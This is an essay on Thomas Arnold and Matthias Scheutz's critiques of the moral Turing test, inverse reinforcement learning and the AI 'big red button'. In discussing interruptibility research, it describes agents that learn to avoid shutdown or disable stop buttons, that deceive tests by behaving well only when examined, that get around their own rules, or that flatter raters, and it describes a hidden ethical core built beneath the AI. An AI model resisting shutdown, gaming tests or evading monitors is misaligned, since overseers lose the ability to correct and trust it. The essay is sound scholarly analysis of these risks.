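# Thomas Arnold on value alignment, the "big red button" and accountable robots

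## Who Thomas Arnold is, and why he rejects the moral Turing test

Thomas Arnold is a researcher in the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence (AI) who has published mainly from the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University in Massachusetts. Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of how people and robots perceive, affect and work with each other. He writes mostly with the laboratory's director, Matthias Scheutz, who holds one doctorate in philosophy and another in cognitive science and computer science. In their joint papers they repeatedly ask what would give people good grounds for trusting a machine with decisions that can wrong somebody. In 2016 they argued that a convincing imitation of human moral judgement would not provide such grounds. In 2017 they argued against the idea that a machine could learn its values simply by watching how people behave, and in 2018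 against relying on an emergency stop, the "big red button". They want machines that have explicit norms, show their reasoning and undergo testing for as long as they run.

Arnold came to robotics from the humanities. He trained in philosophy, classics and religious studies, and took a master's degree in theological studies at Harvard. In *Thomas Arnold / Theology, AI, and Human-Robot Interaction*, an interview with AI and Faith, a network that brings religious thought into debates about technology, he calls his move into the field a "comeuppance". As an undergraduate he had little patience with fellow students who turned every question about meaning and mind into one about what a neural network could do, and he switched to classics because it dealt with flesh-and-blood people. Conversations with Scheutz changed his mind. He decided that if he really believed in the depths of what he had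 studied, it ought to be useful to people designing robots, and that staying away from them was "kind of a cop out".

His current position is uncertain. Tufts University's *A Robot in Care Space* (2023), which announced a class he taught on designing a robot for elder care, describes him as a research associate at the university's Human-Robot Interaction Lab who was still completing a Harvard dissertation on appeals to experience in the philosophy of religion. An undated profile, AI and Faith's *Thomas Arnold*, also describes the dissertation as unfinished. The lab's staff page, *Our Team*, did not list him at the start of December 2026. He is not the Heidelberg philosopher of the same name. Besides his papers with Scheutz, he co-wrote a casebook on ethics for psychologists and helped organise "Coding Caring", a 2019 workshop on AI in care work for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial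 Intelligence.

The same background explains what he distrusts in popular talk about machine ethics, including the trolley problem, a puzzle in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. He told AI and Faith that such puzzles did not seem to capture people and communities trying to live an examined life through symbol, story and ritual. He also dislikes stories in which robots take over the world, though his objection to those is about proportion. On The ConversAItion's podcast *Ethical Human-Robot Interactions*, he granted that AI raises some large-scale issues but said his own job was to worry about "a robot tripping on carpet".

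On the same podcast, he contrasted AlphaGo with a robot waiter, a comparison central to his work with Scheutz. When AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind, beat the human champion at the board game Go, it made moves that experts could not explain. Nobody needed an explanation, because all that mattered was whether it won. But a robot waiter moves among people who may want a glass of water and whom it could hit, so they have to understand what it is doing in order to act around it.

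### Norms, rewards and two kinds of ethical machine

A norm is a shared expectation about what agents should or should not do. People can state it, cite it as a reason and break it. Norms depend heavily on setting. In Arnold's example, a waiter who offers to take a guest's coat at the restaurant door follows a norm, but the same offer ten feet outside would be "highly inappropriate". A robot that has learned only the arm movement, or only that guests often hand over coats, has not learned the norm.

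Much of modern AI learns without norms. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trial which actions earn the most reward. In *Passing the Moral Turing Test* (2020), the philosopher Julia Haas describes an agent that learns to trade off monetary profit against fair dealing in a "gridworld", a toy environment made of squares. Such an agent may end up dealing fairly every time, but it has learned only estimates of which moves earn the most reward. Unless somebody adds one, it has no rule against cheating that it could cite or that an inspector could look up.

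The philosopher James Moor described this difference as one between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent acts in line with ethical requirements because its designers built precautions into it. A robot arm that stops when it touches someone is an example. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and reasons with them. An early example is MedEthEx, a program for medical dilemmas, which *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes. A professional ethicist works through cases such as a patient refusing treatment. She scores how strongly each possible response bears on four duties (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice) and says which response is right. The program then searches for a logical rule that accounts for all her verdicts and applies it to new cases. It needs one definite answer per case, so it cannot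 learn from two ethicists who disagree.

Built-in precautions protect people only in situations that the designers foresaw. Scheutz's laboratory wants robots that can also justify their behaviour, in the words of Tufts University's *Research*, "with recourse to norms and ethical principles". He and Arnold therefore have explicit agents in mind throughout, but the moral Turing test, by design, does not assess whether a machine is one.

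### How the test would run

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a questioner exchange typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine. If the questioner cannot tell which is which, the machine passes. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted the test in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000) by confining the conversation to morality. This seemed attractive because followers of Kant and utilitarians, who have long disagreed about what makes an act right, might still agree that a machine discusses right and wrong as well as a person does.

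Allen and his co-authors noticed that a machine might give itself away, and so fail, by answering better than people do. They therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judge says which of the two is more moral instead of guessing which is the machine. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the person. Wendell Wallach and Allen discussed the idea again, with reservations, in their book *Moral Machines*, and Anne Gerdes and Peter Øhrstrøm used it in 2015 to think through what we should demand of robots. Nobody had by then worked it out as a detailed procedure. In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) attack an idea that researchers kept returning to when they wanted to describe what success would look like.

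They think imitation is the wrong foundation for it, and that three kinds of machine could pass without deserving to.

A deceptive machine could pass a moral Turing test, since the original test rewards successful pretence. That is a flaw in any test, but a worse one in a test of morality, which includes honesty. The judges are also easy to fool. On the podcast Arnold described experiments in which his laboratory told participants that a robot understood only three commands. Once the robot said "no" to an order, participants began to negotiate with it in language they had been told it did not understand. If people overestimate a machine even when they know its limits, their failure to recognise one in conversation is weak evidence about what is inside it.

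A machine that reasons badly could also pass. It may reach an acceptable answer through a stock phrase or an irrelevant regularity in its training. The judge can ask for its reasons, but a system that can produce a decent answer may also be able to produce a decent justification, whether or not that justification had anything to do with the choice.

A machine can also pass the test while doing worse than it could. A rescue robot with heat sensors, for example, might be able to locate three survivors under rubble where a human rescuer would notice one. If it saves only one, it matches the human and passes. The comparative test does not solve this problem, because it requires only that the machine do no worse than the person it is compared with.

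In *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, Thomas and Hussain (2023) cite Arnold and Scheutz in support of a different complaint, that the test examines conversation when morality is mainly about what an agent does. The complaint is fair, but testing actions would not have satisfied Arnold and Scheutz. They also criticize versions of the test based on morally accountable actions, and a machine can imitate actions just as it can imitate remarks.

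### Verification

Arnold and Scheutz propose verification instead. Under this standard, people can inspect a system's principles and inferences and use them to predict how it will act. Engineers also use the word for a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, but Arnold and Scheutz use it more broadly, to mean transparent and accountable reasoning that "reliably" indicates how the system will perform.

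Imagine two robots that hand out the evening tablets in a nursing home. A resident refuses her blood-pressure tablet. Both robots tell her that the decision is hers and that they will let the nurse know, which is an acceptable answer.

The first robot stores two norms in a form staff can read: a resident who is able to decide about her own treatment may refuse a drug, and the nurse must hear of every missed dose. The robot checks the resident's record, finds she is able to decide, and derives its answer from the two norms. The second robot learned by reinforcement. Its reward came from the residents' satisfaction scores, with a bonus for every completed entry in the nurse's log. It learned that insisting lowers the scores and reporting earns the bonus.

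Both robots pass a moral Turing test, because the judge reads the same words from each. When asked why it gave way, each can talk about a patient's right to refuse, the second because its makers trained it on such sentences. The following night, a resident with advanced dementia refuses her heart medicine. According to her record, she cannot make such decisions. The first robot's norm about refusal does not cover her, so it fetches the nurse before accepting the refusal. The second gives way again because it would still lose points for insisting.

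A defender of the test can fairly say that a judge who happened to try the dementia case would have caught the difference. But that judge learns only about the cases he or she thinks to try. Somebody verifying the first robot can work out how it would respond to the dementia case before the case arises with a resident, and may also notice a further problem, such as the robot trusting a record that is a year out of date. Verification does not show that the second robot is bad, and that robot might behave well for years. But an inspector has no basis for predicting its behaviour, and by Arnold and Scheutz's standard that is reason enough to keep it away from the medicines.

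The standard has its own gaps. A robot with clearly written but cruel norms would be predictable and still cruel, and openness would only give people something definite to object to. The robot's reasoning also depends on facts, and a sound inference from a mistaken record can do harm. The largest difficulty is that neural networks, which run the most capable AI systems, do not store norms as readable sentences. Arnold told AI and Faith that "black-box" systems give no transparent access to why they reach their outputs. He and Scheutz partly allow for this in *The "big red button" is too late* (2018) by proposing continual testing in simulation, but they rank it below verification.

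### A defence of the test

The moral Turing test still has defenders. Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, asks whether an AI can act morally at all, and defends the test as "a good sufficiency test" for this. On this view, passing is enough to show that a machine can act morally, but a machine that fails may still be capable of it, since a stilted style or superhuman patience could have given it away.

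That modesty is sensible, but it does not address the problem Arnold and Scheutz raise. They worry about machines that pass the test when they should not, and any such machine would be a counterexample to the claim that passing is sufficient.

The rescue robot is the easiest of their cases for Bohn to accommodate. A person who does a decent thing has acted morally even if someone better would have done more, and we could say the same of a machine, though a fire department choosing between two robots would still want to know which one was doing less than it could. Poor reasoning is harder, and the answer depends on what it means to act morally. Kant's shopkeeper gives every customer the correct change because a reputation for honesty is good for business. If acting morally means doing what a moral agent would do in every possible situation, the shopkeeper qualifies for as long as honesty is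 profitable, and a long enough test will include a day when it isn't. If it means acting for the right reasons, behaviour is evidence about those reasons but can't prove what they are. Deception seems to me the charge that no behavioural defence can fully answer, because a machine that behaves well only while someone is examining it behaves the same during the examination as a sincere one.

A good reply on Bohn's side is that we judge one another in just this way, trusting colleagues without first inspecting their inferences. But colleagues share our biology and much of our upbringing, and they have reputations to lose, while a machine may have none of these. Its designers can also choose to make its reasoning open to inspection, which parents cannot do for a child, and the 2016 paper is addressed to designers. I think the defence shows at most that passing a demanding test is some evidence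 of good conduct. Diane Proudfoot criticised Bohn's paper later in 2024, and he answered her in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

### What people make of machines' moral answers

In 2016 all this was hypothetical, because no machine could sustain a conversation about right and wrong. Large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of human writing to generate text, made such conversations possible, and psychologists began to run the test.

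Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, used ten short scenarios. Some described moral wrongs, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and others described breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain why each act was or was not wrong, and kept the best answer for each scenario. They paired each with the first answer that OpenAI's GPT-4 model gave to the same question, with a cap on its length. A sample of 286 American adults then compared the paired answers on ten qualities without knowing that a machine had written any of them, and only seven people guessed that one had.

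The participants rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous than the students', and agreed with them more. They saw no reliable difference in compassion, emotion or bias. GPT-4's lead was consistent but narrow, with a median overall score of 1.4 on a scale from −10 (preferring the human in every pair) to 10 (preferring the machine in every pair). The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. About 80% of participants were right more than half the time, and the typical participant got seven out of ten. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because it wrote too well, a problem Allen and his colleagues had foreseen.

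The result was similar against a stronger human opponent. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared a later model, GPT-4o, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

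These findings support Arnold and Scheutz on one point. A machine can now do as well as a respected human in a comparative moral Turing test, but a hospital or robot maker can learn very little from that about how the machine will act, because the raters judged finished prose. In the first experiment, the raters didn't need help to see that armed robbery is wrong, so they were largely rating how well the answer explained why. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published response to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the models' perceived superiority to their writing style.

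The appeal of AI ethical advice is probably not only a matter of style. For the pilot study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), researchers showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies first, so that its advice on twenty dilemmas from his column would read like his. Ethics professors and clergy found the two sources equally useful, while randomly recruited participants preferred GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time, as Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports. Since the professors and clergy think about ethics for a living, it would be wrong to dismiss the advice as empty eloquence.

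The judges have biases of their own, as Arnold would expect. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, paid participants for each correct guess about whether a person or a model had written the justification for a choice. Participants were right 64% of the time for one model and 71% for a newer one, though both models belonged to the GPT-3.5 generation and were long out of date when the paper appeared. A more lasting result is that people agreed less with judgements they believed came from an AI, whoever had written them. A verdict in a moral Turing test therefore depends partly on who the judge thinks wrote the answer, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

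None of the rating studies tests whether the stated reasons govern the choice, which is what Arnold and Scheutz most wanted to know. Other experiments come closer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that trivial changes to the labels on the options shift models' moral verdicts. If a label can change the verdict, the moral reasons the model gives cannot fully determine it. A reader who saw only one version of the question could not notice this.

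Researchers who build such tests have begun to make similar points. Haas, who in 2020 hoped to design machines that could pass the moral Turing test, was by 2026 the lead author of a paper in *Nature* about why current tests fall short. One obstacle, which Haas, Bridgers and colleagues call the "facsimile problem", is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. They propose harder tests, including adversarial ones that try to make the imitation break down, whereas Arnold and Scheutz had asked for a machine whose reasoning people could read.

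## Can a machine learn ethics by watching people? The 2017 paper on value alignment

In 2017 Arnold and Scheutz turned from the moral Turing test, which examines a finished machine, to how a machine might acquire its values. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, written with Scheutz's student Daniel Kasenberg, they argue against inferring people's preferences from their behaviour.

Arnold and colleagues were answering a suggestion by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a list of research topics that accompanied an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. Russell and his co-authors doubted that anyone could write down human values for a machine that acts in many areas of life. Even a literal translation of the law would be unsatisfactory, because legislators assume that the people who apply it will do so flexibly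 and already share the background values. Training by reward is also risky, since a very capable system may learn to tamper with the reward signal. They therefore wanted research into systems that acquire values as they run, and wrote that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) "may offer a viable approach". The document gives IRL only that one sentence before turning to alternatives, so Arnold and colleagues attack a firmer proposal than it makes, though Russell had also spoken hopefully of the idea elsewhere.

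### From behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, then trains the learner on that reward. In his blog post *AI Ethics* (2017), Kasenberg gives two reasons for preferring this to plain copying. The learner will meet situations that nobody demonstrated, and its body may differ from the demonstrator's, as when a robot on wheels watches a person on legs. Value alignment means making a system's behaviour fit what people value, and the hope was that IRL would let a robot pick up many small conventions without anyone writing them down.

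The standard mathematics describes the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one to another. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each move from state s to state s′ by action a. The agent tries to maximise the sum of these numbers over time, with later rewards counting for less. The next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history, a condition called the Markov property. An agent therefore loses nothing by forgetting the past, and for any reward function there is a best policy (a rule for choosing actions) that always gives the same action in the same state. The main technical argument of the 2017 paper rests on this fact.

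### What people ask about an action

Arnold and colleagues first object more broadly that people do not judge one another on behaviour alone. If somebody opens a fire hydrant, the neighbours will want to know the person's intention, because it affects which consequences they blame the person for. They may also ask for reasons. "To put out a fire" explains much more than "so that water comes out", and somebody who can give reasons can also discuss a better plan. Norms matter too, and they may conflict. Opening the hydrant to cool off children in a heat wave, for example, might break emergency limits on water use. Finally, the neighbours may ask a counterfactual question, such as whether the person would have opened the hydrant on an ordinary day.

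It is hard to recover norms from a record of what people did. One person may respond to somebody in pain by calling a nurse and another by rushing over to hold the patient's hand. They behave differently but follow the same norm. A robot in a queue might need to explain that it is waiting for a ticket, or that this is how queues work. It can offer neither explanation if it has only associated the word "queue" with a way of standing. Arnold and his co-authors conclude that it is hard to imagine an ethical machine that is not an explicit ethical agent.

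A reward function does somewhat better on the list than Arnold and his co-authors allow. It is a guess at what somebody is trying to achieve, so it gives at least a crude account of intention. An engineer can also calculate what it would recommend if the street were on fire or the hydrant were dry. The paper's case is strongest on norms, because a reward function contains none that the neighbours could cite or dispute.

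### Learning from a thief

An IRL learner also depends on how the people it watches behave. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had recently learned from Twitter users and soon sounded like a fervent Nazi supporter. Arnold and colleagues illustrate the problem with a shopping example. A trinket costs $30 and is worth $60 to the shopper, who has $50. Getting caught shoplifting carries a penalty of 100, and each moment in the shop carries a trivial penalty of 0.1.

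Buying the trinket nets 60 − 30 = 30. A thief keeps the trinket even if caught, so stealing it nets 60 − 100p on average, where p is the chance of being caught. Stealing is better than buying when p is below about 0.3. If the price rose above $50, the shopper could no longer buy the trinket, and stealing it would be better than leaving without it whenever p was below about 0.6. An ordinary reinforcement learner would soon discover this and steal. An IRL learner that watched it would infer a reward that favours stealing, and would steal too.

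Arnold and his coauthors admit that any method that learns morality by observation has this problem. An apprentice that looked for norms among thieves would learn the thieves' norms. They make the narrower claim that the mistake is harder to fix in an IRL system, because nobody can correct the system by talking to it. The example also assumes that the learner adopts the thief's reward as its own. A household robot could infer that its owner likes trinkets and dislikes paying for them, and still not steal one. But it would need some other source for the norm against theft, which is more or less what Arnold and his coauthors are asking for.

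Good teachers would not remove the difficulty entirely. An IRL learner can't control which situations it sees, and in some of them trial and error is unacceptable. A robot should not have to learn by experiment that stabbing people is wrong, for example. Arnold and colleagues point out that norms exist partly so that we don't have to try everything.

### Norms with a history

Their most original objection concerns norms that depend on what happened earlier. They state their example in logical symbols, but a hospital security robot can illustrate it. The robot patrols an east wing and a west wing joined by a single hallway. When it enters the hallway from one wing, it must go on to the other, so the correct turn in the hallway alternates. The robot's state records only which of these three places it is in now.

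For any reward over these three states, at least one optimal policy makes the same turn every time. Arnold and colleagues write that such a policy will break the norms 50 percent of the time, as will a policy of choosing at random. But the fixed policy breaks them more often than that. Suppose the robot starts in the east wing. If it always turns west, its first trip is correct, but on every later trip it enters the hallway from the west, turns west again and breaks a norm. If it always turns east, it breaks a norm on every trip.

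Suppose the robot turns west at random with probability q. It chose its previous turn the same way, so the chance that it has just come from the west is also q. It fails if it turns west twice in a row, with probability q², or east twice in a row, with probability (1 − q)². The failure rate is q² + (1 − q)², which is lowest when q is one half, and even then the robot fails half the time.

No reward over these states singles out the correct patrol, because some policy that breaks the norms will always score at least as well. The authors' conclusion that no reward function captures the correct behaviour is slightly too strong, since a reward of zero for every move makes all policies equally good, including the correct patrol.

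Abel, Dabney and colleagues later proved a more general result about such limits in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). Two of them, David Abel and Michael Littman, had co-written a 2016 paper that proposed reinforcement learning as a framework for ethical decisions, which Arnold and colleagues criticise. One of the tasks in the 2021 paper needs no memory. A robot must use a different tool in each of two rooms, but it doesn't matter which tool goes with which room. A reward that makes both arrangements the best possible must make both tools equally good in each room, so using the same tool twice is just as good, and no Markov reward can exclude it. But Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that, for any finite environment and task of the kinds they study, either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. Designers of small systems can therefore check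 whether they face this problem.

In the hospital example, one bit of memory solves the problem. If the designer splits the hallway into two states, "came from the east" and "came from the west", a reward for crossing to the other wing produces the correct patrol. Arnold and colleagues call this "moral splitting". They don't deny that it works, but they object that something outside IRL has to decide which states to split. In an everyday example from Kasenberg's blog, whether you owe rent today depends on whether you have already paid this month, but a robot watching tenants has no way to identify this beforehand as the fact to remember.

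Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) consider three options in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*. If the designers know which facts a norm will depend on, they practically know the norm already and have little need for IRL. If they store the robot's whole history, the robot never enters the same state twice, which Kasenberg and colleagues think makes learning intractable. The remaining option is for the system to learn what to remember along with the reward. The researchers concede that this could work, perhaps using neural networks with an internal memory, but worry that people could not interpret the result.

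### The care robot and consent

The same paper tests the objection on a robot that should care for a patient only if the patient's most recent signal gave consent. At each time step, the patient gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, and otherwise sends no signal. The state records whether the patient is giving consent at the current step, whether the patient is withdrawing it, and whether the robot gave care at the previous step. In each of 500 trials, an IRL program inferred a reward from 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each, then acted on it. In every trial, the program acted wrongly in 30 to 70% of time steps.

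This looks like a clear demonstration, but the set-up has a flaw. Because the state includes the robot's last action, a robot that has obeyed so far can tell from it what the patient wants. It need only follow a signal when one comes and otherwise carry on as before. A reward for every step that follows this rule would make it the best policy, so the task does not break the Markov property in the way the authors say it does. (The rule is fragile, since after a single slip the robot would persist in its mistake until the next signal.)

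The more likely cause is the kind of reward the program could learn. It had one feature for each of the six possible states, which suggests that its rewards depended on the state alone, not the action. Signals arrive at random and the record of care simply copies the latest action, so the next state depends only on chance and that action. With state-only rewards, the best action in one state is therefore the best in all of them. The robot would either always give care or never give it, and would be wrong about half the time, which fits the results. The three-state example still supports the paper's argument, but this experiment adds little to it.

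Their alternative is norm inference, which means learning an explicit logical rule, rather than a reward, from observed behaviour. Their program searches through formulas in linear temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". It favours short formulas that the demonstrations satisfy much better than random behaviour would. To measure how badly some behaviour breaks a rule, it finds the fewest time steps that must be deleted for the rest to comply, with later steps counting for less. Each formula also determines what history the robot must track.

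Kasenberg and colleagues did not run norm inference on the consent task. They wrote the consent norm by hand to generate the demonstrations, and said that norm inference could find it "in principle" but would take a long time. They tested norm inference on a 4×4 grid instead, in 50 trials where the demonstrator pursued randomly generated rewards and followed no norm. In many cases, the learner earned about as much reward by following the inferred rules as the demonstrator did. Norm inference can apparently work even when the demonstrator follows no norm, but because the paper never tests the two methods on the same task, it cannot show which learns norms better.

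### Norms as constraints

The 2017 paper proposes a hybrid architecture in which the system still uses reinforcement learning, but explicitly stored norms limit what it may do. The agent first finds the options that best satisfy the norms and then maximises reward among them. In the paper's example, an agent on a 3×3 grid can finish in either of two corners. The upper-left corner is easier to reach and may give more reward, but a norm forbids it, so the agent learns the route to the upper-right corner. People could teach such a system new norms in ordinary language, and it could infer others from behaviour.

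A designer could get the same route by attaching a large penalty to the forbidden corner, but a big enough reward elsewhere could outweigh the penalty, which can't happen with a norm that takes priority over reward. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper from the Tufts laboratory, adds that a system without explicit norms cannot represent a conflict between two norms, so it cannot give a genuine explanation of how it resolved one.

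Writing a norm down creates another difficulty, which Arnold and Scheutz (2023) discuss in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*. A robot ordered to keep silent on the ward at night would follow the letter of that norm but miss its point if it said nothing when a patient fell. They argue that reinforcement learning from data does not capture the spirit of a norm, and that rigid interpretation often misses it too. They want systems that combine data with common-sense inference about what a norm is for. This is a change of emphasis from 2017, when the main task was to get norms into the machine in a form people could read.

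Other researchers have since built their own hybrids. *HAVA* (Varys, Sobey and colleagues, 2025) separates mandatory rules, such as speed limits and priority at junctions, from social norms that a neural network learns from examples of driving. If the agent chooses an action the rules forbid, the system substitutes the closest permitted one. The agent also has a "reputation" between 0 and 1, which drops when it departs from either the rules or the norms and recovers gradually when it complies. A low reputation reduces the rewards the agent gets for its task.

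They tested the method in a traffic simulator, on a car that had to cross a busy junction. The simulated human drivers took 217 to 225 time steps, or about 22 seconds:

| Version | Typical crossing time (steps) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 150 | Legal, but accelerated aggressively |
| Learned norms only | 160 | Accelerated like a person, then crossed without stopping and endangered other cars |
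| Both, with slow recovery of reputation | 225 | Waited at the junction much as the human drivers did |

A statistical test found no difference between the combined version's driving and the human examples. This supports the case for hybrids, with some reservations. The "human" drivers came from a traffic model, and the method worked only after the researchers slowed the recovery of reputation to 45 steps; at 15 steps the car still crossed too fast. Varys and colleagues also accept that the learned norms are not readable. Reputation is a form of memory, but it records only how well the agent has behaved. Both sets of norms depend only on the current state, so the method would need a further bit of memory to handle the hospital patrol.

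### Human feedback and written principles

Developers of today's language models mostly train them on human preferences rather than with IRL in its 2017 form. They ask people to compare a model's answers, train a second network to predict those preferences, and then train the model to produce answers that score well. The objection about history mostly doesn't apply here, because the scoring network reads the whole conversation, which Kasenberg and colleagues thought intractable. A model hardly ever sees the same conversation twice, but large neural networks generalise well enough from one to another that the model can still learn. The shoplifting problem remains, because if the people comparing answers prefer flattery, the model learns to flatter.

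Developers have also begun to write their norms down. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, introduces a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. The new version has five headings: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant social and professional norms, and that an updated chain of command explains how to resolve conflicts between instructions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He thinks the new one is still a set of principles and rules of action, and welcomes its longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions.

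Much of this is close to what Arnold and Scheutz wanted. Like the 2023 paper, a passage that Mowshowitz quotes warns against models that follow instructions only literally. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and tells the model not to treat a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision already made. This limit on inferring people's preferences from their behaviour is sensible, and the care robot would need it too.

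But in the hybrid architecture the stored norm itself restricts the choice of action, while a document like the Spec guides the training of a neural network, which stores no readable rules. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI acknowledges that current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and is exploring ways to train them to internalise it. Anyone can now read the norms OpenAI wants its models to follow and complain when a model breaks one, but cannot predict from the norms alone what a model will do, so publishing them meets only half of what accountability requires by the standard of verification that Arnold and Scheutz set in 2016.

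Some researchers think a revised form of IRL could supply part of the rest. In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) complain, much as Arnold and colleagues did, that current training mixes safety norms into the rest of the model, where people can neither inspect nor easily edit them. They propose learning a separate reward model from expert data, which auditors could attack, correct and reuse with other systems. The design has not yet had a full trial, and they note that the simple models that are easiest to edit often generalise poorly to complex data, while the deep networks that generalise best are hard to edit safely.

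## Why a stop button comes too late: the 2018 paper and its ethical core

Operators will want to be able to switch a machine off, however it gets its values. In the mid-2010s several researchers worked on what became known as the "big red button", a way to interrupt an AI system, designed so that the system has no incentive to resist. *Newsweek* claimed in a headline that Google's version "could save the world from AI". In *The "big red button" is too late*, Arnold and Scheutz grant that such a button may work, but object that somebody has to notice a wrong before pressing it, and by then the system may have done a lot of harm.

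### Three ways to keep the button working

A system that learns by reinforcement usually gets no reward while it is off, so it may learn to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Orseau and Armstrong, gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Trying to fetch a box therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have the boxes. Another robot might learn to disable its stop button. The remedy is to make the robot learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Q-learning, a common method, already does this if the interruptions leave the robot enough chances to explore. It rates each action by the best thing the robot could do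 next, so a forced halt doesn't lower the rating. Sarsa, a related method, rates actions by what the robot actually does next, so it needs a small change.

Mark Riedl proposed hiding the interruption from the robot instead. In *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017), the button disconnects the robot's sensors and motors from the world and connects them to a simulation. The robot goes on working and collecting reward there while the operator steers its body out of danger. The body may then be far from its work, and the robot would lose reward on the way back. Riedl and Harrison therefore duplicate the program. One copy, which has stopped learning, walks the body back, while the other keeps collecting reward in the simulation until the body reaches a place that yields as much reward as any it has known. They tested the idea only in a small grid world. An uninterrupted agent could earn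 9,967 points in a trial there, while one that was first interrupted after training earned 5,655. The difference gives some idea of how much an agent could gain by disabling the button.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) relies on the robot's uncertainty about what people want. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to allow the plan or switch the robot off. As an invented example, suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the person. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person knows which it is, only a good plan goes ahead, so waiting is worth 5 on average. A robot that aims at the person's benefit therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone.

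This depends on the person being a good judge. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 5 − 8e, and the robot does better to act without asking when e is above 3/8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a subtler model of error, in which people go wrong mostly when little is at stake, but even then the robot has no reason to wait if the person's judgment is poor enough. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

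### Before anyone presses it

None of this work was meant to settle who would notice that a system was doing wrong, or when, or how much damage it would do first. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has given the robot a correct reward function. Arnold and Scheutz think this leaves out most of the ethical problem, since a robot that lets people stop it may still have learned something terrible before they do.

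People may also notice a danger and do nothing. Arnold and Scheutz mention the self-driving cars that Uber put on the streets of San Francisco in 2016. A cyclists' organisation warned that the cars made dangerous right turns, but the company refused to take them off the road. Even a perfectly reliable button would not have helped, because the people who could have pressed it did not want to.

The complaint about timing doesn't fit all three proposals equally well. Orseau and Armstrong allow for automatic interruptions, for instance when a robot reaches the edge of a cliff. The robot in the off-switch game announces its plan before it acts, so a stop can prevent the harm. But an automatic trigger covers only dangers somebody has thought of, and the person in the game has to recognise a bad plan on hearing it. The better objection to these two designs is that they assume somebody can recognise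 a wrong.

Arnold and Scheutz want people to anticipate violations instead of working out afterwards what happened. They criticize a 2017 proposal to fit robots with an "ethical black box" on the same grounds, because it would record decisions for later investigators. They also want to keep the principles that a system has to satisfy out of its reach, so that it can't learn to get around them. For example, a rule against hitting pedestrians affects a car only when the car's detector reports a pedestrian. If further learning changes the detector so that it misses people, the car can run somebody over without breaking the rule as its software applies it.

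Arnold and Scheutz also demand continual testing, because a system that learns may have changed since it last passed. They cite Volkswagen's diesel cars as a warning of how such tests can fail. By their account, the engineers found a way to recognise an exhaust test from how the driver used the gas pedal, and made the engine pollute less during the test. In 2015 the company said that the deception affected 11 million cars. Exposing such a system takes a test that it cannot recognise. A stop button would have been useless here too, because the cars gave inspectors no reason to press it.

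### How the ethical core works

Arnold and Scheutz expect most AI systems to be implicit ethical agents at best, so they plan for a tester who knows nothing about how the system works inside. The AI runs in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer that another program can copy, pause or stop. The ethical core is a layer beneath the virtual machine, next to the hardware, where it can intercept sensor input and motor commands. The AI cannot access this layer and, if the design works, cannot find out that it exists.

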